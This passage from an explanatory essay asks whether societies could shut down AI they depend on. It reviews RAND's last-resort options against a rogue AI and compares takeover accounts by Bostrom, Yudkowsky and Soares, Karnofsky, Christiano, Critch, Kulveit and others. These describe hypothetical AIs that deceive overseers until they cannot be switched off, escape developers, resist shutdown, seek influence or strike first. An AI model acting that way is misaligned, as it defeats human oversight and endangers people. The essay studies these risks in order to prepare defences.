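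Limiting chips would reduce how many copies of an open-weight model could run, but it couldn't remove the model. By NVIDIA's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million copies need about 17,000 chips and 16 megawatts. An operation of that size has suppliers, electricity bills and probably a building that officials could visit. But 57 copies need only one chip, which somebody could keep in an office. Officials could probably prevent an open-weight AI from secretly becoming a large workforce, but not from running at all.

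Chip limits would also require cloud companies to check what their customers run, including work those customers may have good reasons to keep private. A cloud company that checked less would attract customers from the others. A common rule would help within one country, though customers might still move their work abroad.

When nobody can remove the model, people can still make its targets harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses containing an AI this way, by protecting infrastructure. The same defences would also work against open-weight models and against people who misuse an obedient AI. They would help less against a model that already has permission to run the infrastructure, because it wouldn't need to break in.

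### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), assesses three extreme responses that the United States might carry out quickly and alone if a dangerous AI had spread around the world and none of the milder steps had worked. The AI in this scenario threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintainers, so it is more capable than a human-level AI that still needs people to repair its power lines.

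The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear warhead far above the ground. The pulse causes sudden high voltages in wires, which can destroy connected electronics. At full strength it would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Nobody could find out how much damage a pulse would do to data centres without setting one off.

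A single explosion would produce a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. To Russia or China, the operation would look like the start of a nuclear war.

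The pulse might also do more harm to people than to the AI. Long wires pick up more of its energy than short ones, so it could badly damage the power grid while computers inside a shielded building kept running on generators. People would then have to fight the AI without electricity or telephones. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for a successful attack could hold, and notes that if officials knew where the AI was running, cutting power to those data centres would do less damage.

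The United States might instead try to shut down the internet, for which Vermeer considers three methods.

- Disrupting routing. Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
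- Disabling the name system. This system translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- Disconnecting cables and exchanges. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links, so some traffic would get through.

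Vermeer considers an attack on the domain name system the most manageable of these options and thinks a complete physical disconnection would be impossible in any useful time. All three would disrupt banking, public safety and industrial controls, and cause enormous economic harm. None would remove the AI from the machines it was already on, so people would have to find and clear those machines without using the internet to coordinate.

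The last option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing time, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter would have one advantage, since its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. But to win, it might need as much independence as the AI it was hunting, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Building an off-switch into the vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

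Vermeer judges specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. It would also do less damage to infrastructure, if it stayed under control. RAND's study covers only what one country could do at short notice, and Vermeer expects that planning with other countries beforehand would create better options. For example, governments could agree in advance which data centres each would isolate, so they wouldn't have to negotiate while the AI was spreading.

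### Making a shutdown cheaper in advance

Preparation can make the milder steps easier to use, and so reduce the chance that anyone needs the extreme ones. In the earlier example of an economy that relied on AI for half its output, 80% of that work had no fallback, and a 30-day stop cost about $1 trillion. If only 20% had no fallback, the same stop would cost about $255 billion. Stopping the AI to prevent a $10 trillion disaster would then break even if the disaster had about a 2.6% chance of happening, down from 10%.

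If the country needed such a stop once in 50 years, the saving would be worth about $15 billion a year, or 0.05% of its output, which is a modest sum for a country. But keeping ten extra dispatchers at $70,000 each would cost a haulage firm $700,000 a year, or about $2,300 per lorry. Most of the benefit would go to supermarkets, shoppers and the officials who might have to order the stop, so the firm is unlikely to keep the dispatchers unless its rivals have to do the same or somebody else pays.

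The dispatchers also need practice. Within three months, the Polish doctors seem to have become worse at finding growths, which suggests an annual refresher might be too rare. The firm could have its dispatchers plan some routes without AI every week. Their plans would probably be worse, so fuel bills would rise slightly and some deliveries would arrive late. A manager under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to let the dispatchers merely approve the AI's plan and record it as practice.

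Contracts with several suppliers cost less than keeping a full human workforce. The firm still has to connect its software to each supplier's model and test that each can do the whole job, and it may lose a discount for buying everything from one company. The second supplier will also charge for keeping chips free to take over the work. This protection weakens if one model is clearly best, because firms will send it nearly all their work and let their connections to the others fall out of date.

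A staged shutdown lets officials stop the AI's functions in order, starting with those where it could do a lot of harm but few people would miss it, such as changing software. Food deliveries would continue until hauliers had a replacement. For this to work, companies would have to give the AI separate credentials for each function, so that cancelling one didn't affect the others. That takes engineering work, and an agent that has to ask for access is less convenient than one that can already reach everything. A supplier that promised a single agent for the whole business might therefore win customers from a more careful competitor.

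Stopping an AI in stages also warns it. An unaligned model that loses one permission may predict that it will lose the rest, and could use them to resist while it still has them. So officials should simultaneously remove all the access that would help it escape or sabotage the changeover, even if they leave it dispatching freight for another month.

Drills can test whether these measures work. In the exercise by Smith and colleagues, participants only discussed a crisis. In a drill, somebody would have to switch off a real AI and deliver real food without it. Short drills are cheap but may be misleading, because shops can sell from stock for a day. A long drill at the hypothetical haulage firm would leave about 225 lorries idle, because its dispatchers can plan for only 75.

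The firm could avoid this problem by planning 75 lorries by hand for a fortnight while the AI handled the rest, then switching to a different 75. This would test the dispatchers and their records at a tolerable cost. It wouldn't show whether every haulier could manage at the same time, when they would all want to hire the same retired dispatchers. A regulator would have to arrange a regional drill to find out, and either compensate firms for lost business or make their competitors take part. Otherwise, firms that took drills seriously would lose customers to those that didn't.

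Governments could also limit AI in essential services. They might bar it from some functions altogether, or let one developer's models handle no more than a third of a country's payments. A limit by developer would be better suited to a fault in one family of models, because the other two-thirds of payments could continue. But people would have to use slower or less accurate methods, or the second-best model. In health care this could mean more missed diagnoses, so a blanket ban might well do more harm than good. Countries that compete economically or militarily would also be reluctant to accept limits that their rivals had refused.

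### Keeping strong models inside the company

A developer can prevent public dependence on a dangerous model by never releasing it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff are debating whether to keep future advanced models for internal use only. Stopping a model won't disrupt hospitals or hauliers if they have never used it. Keeping the model internal also means that customers don't receive the weights, which would let them continue running it after the developer had stopped.

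Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. A company may also give an internal model fewer safeguards than a product and more access to company systems. That access could include research, monitoring software and perhaps the weights of other models, which would help the model avoid a shutdown.

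A company can more easily pause a model that only its own staff use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task from start to finish, and then restored limited access. It still considers experience with real use valuable because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Keeping a model entirely unused would avoid the danger of unexpected behaviour but would also prevent people from learning about the model's faults.

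Holding a model back is expensive for its developer. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It said that the cost and the delay to its research were great. Astra models were on sale by November, so OpenAI had only delayed their release.

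Competition makes it harder for a developer to withhold its best model from sale permanently. A developer that sells only its second-best model earns less money to spend on chips, and customers may leave if a rival releases something better. The developer can recover part of the loss by using its best model to do research and write software faster than its rivals can. But the engineers it would need to shut the model down may then come to rely on it as heavily as hauliers rely on theirs.

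## What the argument adds to accounts of AI takeover

Keeping a strong model inside the company would do little to prevent the best-known kind of AI takeover, in which the AI wins before anyone depends on it. In other accounts, AIs get their power from being integrated into the economy. Some writers instead think integration would be harmless or would even keep the peace. The accounts differ on whether a takeover needs integration, when people lose the ability to stop the AI, and what evidence would count against each account.

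### Winning before the economy depends on it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a sudden takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's scenario, an AI becomes good at AI research, improves itself and soon far surpasses people. While it is weak, it behaves well because people would switch it off if they knew its goals. It stops behaving well once they can no longer switch it off, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". By then it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world.

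Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its developers want, and that one built with current methods would kill everyone. In the book's illustrative story, an AI escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers over the internet, and releases an engineered disease. The disease causes a labor shortage, so people hand more work to AI. The economy comes to depend on AI late in this story, and the AI causes that dependence on purpose.

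Fallbacks would barely help in such a case. A haulage firm that had kept all 20 of its dispatchers could deliver food without the AI, but the dispatchers couldn't stop the AI from making a virus. People lose the ability to shut the AI down when it copies itself to computers outside the developer's control, which might happen before the developer has sold anything. Only precautions inside the developer, such as monitoring and offline training, would come early enough.

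The account of a sudden takeover depends heavily on AI improving quickly. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he expects a gap of months or years between nearly human-level AI and AI that advances science very fast, which is slower than some accounts assume. He said he would be tempted to work on other problems if people could adapt to each change. A sudden takeover would therefore be less likely if several developers' AIs improved steadily over a long period with none far ahead, and more likely if AIs designed their own successors without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that such full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

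Faster progress also makes the argument about integration less relevant. A haulage firm takes years to lose its dispatchers and routing software, but an AI that became superintelligent within months wouldn't need to wait that long. The break-in at Hugging Face is modest evidence that trouble can start before anyone depends on an AI.

### Winning by weight of numbers

Karnofsky's account of AI takeover involves hundreds of millions of ordinary AIs rather than a single brilliant one. Integration into the economy gives them the means to take over, because firms pay for their chips, connect them to payment systems and get used to following their instructions. Without integration, the AIs would have to steal these resources and influence or earn them in secret.

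In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared handing work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees who are together much more powerful than people. He said that undoing this eventually becomes impossible because people have no other options left and the AIs could stop them from trying.

People may come to depend on an AI before it can stop them from shutting it down. The haulage firm loses its alternative to the AI when its last dispatcher retires, but the AI may still be unable to prevent it from hiring and training new ones. During that interval a shutdown would be painful, but people could prepare for it and then carry it out. The argument about shutdown is largely about how long the interval lasts and whether people would use it. The account of a sudden takeover has no such interval, because the AI can stop people before they depend on it.

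A takeover by numbers would fail if most AIs sided with people. Karnofsky suggested to Wiblin and Harris that safe AIs might keep dangerous ones in check by outnumbering them, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. Human-level AIs might also do the equivalent of thousands of years of safety research in a few months. Karnofsky sees a lot to dislike in relying on this, since people would be asking AIs they don't yet trust to make AI trustworthy, but he thinks it could work. A large AI workforce could therefore either attempt a takeover or help prevent one. Much depends on whether all the leading models share a fault, which also determines whether a haulier can safely switch to a rival developer's model.

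Karnofsky also doubts that a takeover would kill everyone, because the AIs might give up very little by leaving people one planet. People would still have lost power over the future.

### Losing control without a revolt

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts, and AI systems revolt only in the second. The first part starts from the fact that machines learn most easily to pursue what people can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, so an AI that runs a police force might lower the reported figure by suppressing complaints. People notice some of these failures and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complex for them to correct. Many people vaguely sense that something is wrong, but the figures keep improving and, for a while, they really are getting richer. Countries that slow their adoption of AI fall behind economically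 and militarily.

In this part of the essay, a minister who wanted to shut the AI down would have to justify it with statistics that the AI had learned to improve, because nobody finds an obvious warning sign such as strange code or a dead body.

In the second part of Christiano's account, training has produced some AIs that seek influence. They make themselves useful at first, because useful systems get more work. Eventually people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning many automated systems going wrong together. From then on, these AIs gain more from a breakdown than from cooperating. Christiano expects a war, natural disaster or cyberattack to set off the breakdown, since recovery would first become impossible at such a moment. Of all the accounts, this one explains most clearly when shutdown stops being possible, and its answer depends almost entirely on what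 fallbacks people have.

He also points out that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to adopt a larger remedy.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce AIs that seek influence. Many different goals would lead an AI to seek it, but training changes a model gradually and might instil roughly the right goals before the model is sophisticated enough to scheme. Evidence that models keep those goals as they become more capable would count against the second part of his argument, about influence-seeking AIs. The first part, about AIs whose work only looks good in the figures, would be weaker if people had better ways to judge whether that work is good.

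One reader objected that such a story sounds more peaceful than it is, because any effective army would be robotic by then, so force would decide the outcome even if nobody fired a shot. Christiano does include a version in which generals give an order and find that the machines ignore it.

The essay assumes that AI has spread widely through society, which Christiano thought less likely the faster AI improved. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that Christiano went on a podcast in November 2026 to warn of very rapid progress. Mowshowitz also wrote that AIs able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. If they did, Christiano's caveat would apply, and much of the danger would arise inside AI companies before the wider economy had time to become dependent on AI.

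Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, told the story of the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), two years before the version that Stix and colleagues priced. In it, companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. Eventually they use up farmland, water and even oxygen.

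Critch tells the story three times, changing details such as whether engineers or managers lose their jobs first and whether banks automate or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. In the third version, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but officials can't do it without a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive".

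His story changes how much being able to switch suppliers helps. If a rival's AI can take over the haulage firm's routes, stopping one faulty model causes little disruption. But when the danger comes from competition among all the companies, stopping one does nothing about it, because the others take over its work and the competition continues.

A commenter asked Critch why an automated company that served its shareholders would use resources against their interests, for example by depleting the oxygen they need. Critch's answer is already in the production web story, where the companies' true objectives are opaque and differ from what their owners want. The story therefore requires unaligned AI, although no AI has to rebel. Pollution is a partial exception, because each company might serve its own shareholders while the companies together poison everyone. Governments have long regulated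 such problems, and the story is less likely wherever they still can.

### How "Gradual Disempowerment" removes the need for people

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they have always needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. AI could remove that need by doing these things more cheaply, even if every AI did what its operator wanted.

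In the economy, people first lose their wages. A haulier who employs dispatchers has to treat them well enough that they don't leave, and they can refuse to send out a lorry with bad brakes. When an AI replaces the dispatchers, they lose both their work and their power to refuse. As wages shrink, companies earn less from serving ordinary households and more from serving one another. People also let AIs choose their purchases and investments, because AIs choose better. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, but they may become richer, so it could look like an economic boom. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure even what they need.

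Culture has so far needed people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AIs can write, recommend and repeat ideas without human help, so ideas that harm people could last much longer. One such idea might be that handing power to AI is progress and that objecting to it is backward. People would also hear this idea from AI companions they had grown fond of.

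*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a likely stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. It also warns against treating all deference as a loss of power. People lose something important when an assistant distorts their view of reality, but not when they follow its advice about a boiler.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so a government that impoverished its workers would soon lose much of its own income. *Position*, a conference version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Some oil states already work roughly like this. A government with automated police would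 also have less to fear from a revolt, because it would not depend on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Each loss of human influence, whether over the economy, the state or culture, makes the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and a state that no longer needs workers' taxes is more willing to listen to them. Culture then gives people reasons to think this is fair.

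In this scenario, every AI may remain able to obey a shutdown order within a second, but nobody gives one. No single step justifies a shutdown, since each makes something cheaper or better. A company or country that stops alone loses to those that carry on. People's incomes come to depend on AI through dividends or state benefits, so a shutdown would make them poor. Those who still want a shutdown can no longer force one, because a strike has no effect when nobody needs the strikers' work.

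This account requires only the first four of the argument's five premises. The AI doesn't have to put itself out of reach, because the people who could stop it either no longer want to or no longer have the influence to do so. This makes the account harder to refute with shutdown tests, since a model that always complied would be as consistent with it as one that resisted.

People also have less control today than the account might suggest. A majority of voters who wanted a company to switch off one data centre couldn't reliably make it happen, and certainly not quickly. So people may never have had some of the control that the paper describes as lost.

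Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome permanent, which is a much stronger claim than calling it hard to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, a country that never uses its off-switch but could rebuild its fallbacks in ten years hasn't been permanently disempowered. A country with automated police and a government that ignored its citizens would come much closer to meeting the standard.

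The paper's proposed remedies are to measure people's influence, limit AI's influence and strengthen human institutions. But according to the conference version, nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

### Replies to "Gradual Disempowerment"

The researcher Tom Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), he argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AIs did earn a lot, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to citizens. He adds that whoever has the money decides which films, friends and ideas AIs produce.

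In an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, Rob Wiblin raised a similar point, that if people own all the AIs, they also receive the profits. According to the interview's summary, Duvenaud thinks ordinary competition can produce a race to the bottom even if everybody's AI is perfectly aligned with its owner.

Kulveit answers Davidson by questioning what ownership is worth. Property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, and people might lose control of the state. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how it is spent. Human shareholders might likewise still own companies that ignore them. Wages also give people something to fall back on if they lose what they own. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may not be able to.

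One weakness of the comparison with kings is that kings rarely lost power without noticing. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded, and James II fled an invasion. If that is how rulers lose power, people would probably also fight over losing power to AI, and the process would look more like an ordinary takeover.

Davidson's hardest question is why the few dozen people who run the leading companies and governments would let themselves lose control. If developers had solved alignment, these people could ask an honest AI where events were leading and make a deal to prevent their loss of control. He guesses that scenarios in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI are a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. The argument is persuasive that the elite would keep control, but it offers little comfort to anyone else, because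 whoever controlled the off-switch would have no particular reason to use it for other people's benefit.

Davidson also makes the best case he can against his own view. He imagines AIs that don't seek power but are slightly misaligned, in a world where anyone who wants to keep up must use AIs that spend over 99% of what they produce on their own worthless projects. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and they prefer AIs that don't tell them the truth about it. He found this scenario more coherent than he had expected, but still unlikely. He doubts that such half-aligned AI would last, because people could set millions of AIs to work on improving it.

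He also suggests leaving much of the problem until later, since a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond with better tools. The argument about dependence is a strong objection to waiting, because the remedy may become more expensive every year.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, roughly AI that lets people correct it and helps them do so, would solve this problem. It would help a minister who wanted to know what had gone wrong, but less so if the AI answered to a company that didn't want to be corrected.

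Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be so passive, and criticises gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

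But some people would oppose this resistance. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI, which would defend the system and encourage further dependence. A dispute over shutdown would then become a conflict between people, as in Critch's civil war. The Luddites are also a discouraging example, since the machines they opposed stayed in use. Protest is probably most effective while a strike can still stop the lorries, which is another reason not to wait.

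### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect integration to be much slower and easier to manage. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations want proof that a system works and regulators often require it.

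Narayanan and Kapoor list many partial controls rather than relying on one off-switch, including audits, monitoring, limited access, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that halt a system automatically. Stock exchanges tightened their circuit breakers after automated trading was thought to have contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work, with market pressure helping because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They are less keen on having a person approve every decision, because either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses to a less careful rival. Something like this happened to the haulage firm's last five dispatchers.

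They argue that an unaligned AI would rarely be given essential work, because it would first have to prove itself on less important tasks. A robot that stole paperclips because somebody wanted them quickly would fail at this stage. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, since the risk might be zero, and they treat deception by AI as an engineering problem.

The slow spread of a technology doesn't prevent dependence on it. Electricity took decades to change factories, and it is now among the hardest things to switch off. A 20-year delay would give hauliers more time to keep fallbacks, but they would also face 20 more years of competitive pressure to remove them. Tests on minor tasks are good at exposing an incompetent AI but much worse at exposing one that behaves well because it is being tested. The essay also leaves out military AI, where rivalry between countries may be strongest.

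The emphasis on partial controls is a useful correction to the argument about shutdown, because containing an AI often costs less than stopping it. The correction holds only as long as companies don't drop the controls to save money.

Two critics dispute the comparison between AI and normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the disagreement to whether AI will eventually do everything people can. That may be the right question for jobs, but it is too strict a test for shutdown, since an AI can become hard to remove without matching people at everything.

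Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since explained, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AIs that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This brings him slightly closer to Bostrom on what could go wrong, but hardly any closer on how fast the economy would change.

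Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe alignment as one defence among many and resilience as the most neglected. Fallbacks are a form of resilience, so here they want much the same thing as people who fear an unstoppable AI. The two groups disagree about open models. The 2025 essay recommends open-source AI to keep a few companies from gaining too much power, but acknowledges that this could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

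### Peace through law and trade

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. Laws and mutual advantage already restrain banks and neighbours, so people can live safely among them without being able to switch them off.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for relying on law in this way. In a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", he wrote that shared laws which keep the peace matter more in the long run than machines with the right values. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by computer copies of human brains. Ordinary people earn no wages but live on investments, and the copies have reason to respect those investments because the same laws protect their own property. Integration helps because an AI that uses people's courts and banks would be worse off if they collapsed.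 In this world people would give up the power to switch off law-abiding AIs at will, and would rely on courts to punish AIs that break the law.

European settlers in North America enforced contracts strictly among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. A legal system can protect its powerful members while letting them rob outsiders, so it would protect people from AIs only if the AIs lost something by excluding them. Hanson seems less troubled than most by AIs eventually replacing us. In 2023 he argued that much fear of AI is really fear of a future whose inhabitants won't share our values, which he thinks we would face with human descendants too.

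In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein model people and misaligned, human-level AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Because people might switch the AIs off or retrain them, the AIs have a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to act before they do.

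One proposed solution is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. A promise to treat AIs kindly would have little effect, but trade gives both sides benefits that last only while they keep the peace.

Economic integration can lead an AI to prefer an attack even while it raises the AI's gains from trade. In an example with invented numbers, an AI gains 10 units a year from trade and discounts the future by 5% a year, so permanent peace is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. A successful attack is worth 1,000 and a failed one nothing, so the AI should keep the peace as long as its chance of winning is below 20%. If integration doubles the gains from trade, that threshold rises to 40%. But integration also gives the AI access to payments, software and chips. If that access raises its chance of winning from 15% to 45%, the AI goes from preferring peace to preferring an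 attack.

Integration therefore protects people only while the gains from trade grow faster than the AI's prospects in a fight. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war. Robots would weaken this protection because the AI would need less from people. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still sell their work to AIs that were better at everything, because the AIs could spend their own time on more valuable tasks. The economics is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work of most horses was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

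Property rights would also make AIs harder to shut down. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs must deceive or blackmail people to get a headquarters, but an AI that could own property could rent one openly. A government that kept the power to switch the AI off at will could also hardly promise to respect its property. Under Salib and Goldstein's approach, people would therefore weaken their ability to shut AIs down in order to gain another protection, which is reasonable only if they could no longer rely on shutdown.

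Even a lasting peace between people and AIs might leave people with little say over humanity's future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises a distinction by Bales between AIs that exercise power over people, AIs that undermine people's ability to get what they want, and AIs that play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Trade could prevent the first two without preventing the third.

### The accounts compared

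| Account | Does it need integration? | When does shutdown stop being possible? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares) | No | When the AI gets out, perhaps before release | Steady progress, with several AIs of similar ability |
| Weight of numbers (Karnofsky) | Yes, for chips, money and access | When AIs hold sites people can't find or won't attack | AIs that expose one another or side with people |
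| *What failure looks like* (Christiano) | Yes | When people couldn't recover from many systems failing together | Better measures of good work, and AIs that don't seek influence |
| Production web (Critch) | Yes | When people need the companies to survive | Owners or governments that can still direct the companies |
| "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit and colleagues) | Yes | The switch may always work, but people lose the power to get it used | People who keep their influence after their labour loses its value |
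| "AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Expects it to be slow and manageable | Not expected, because many partial controls remain | Fast adoption in essential work, or firms dropping controls to save money |
| Law and trade (Hanson; Salib and Goldstein) | Yes, as protection | People give up part of this power in return for peace | AIs that gain more from seizing property than from trade |
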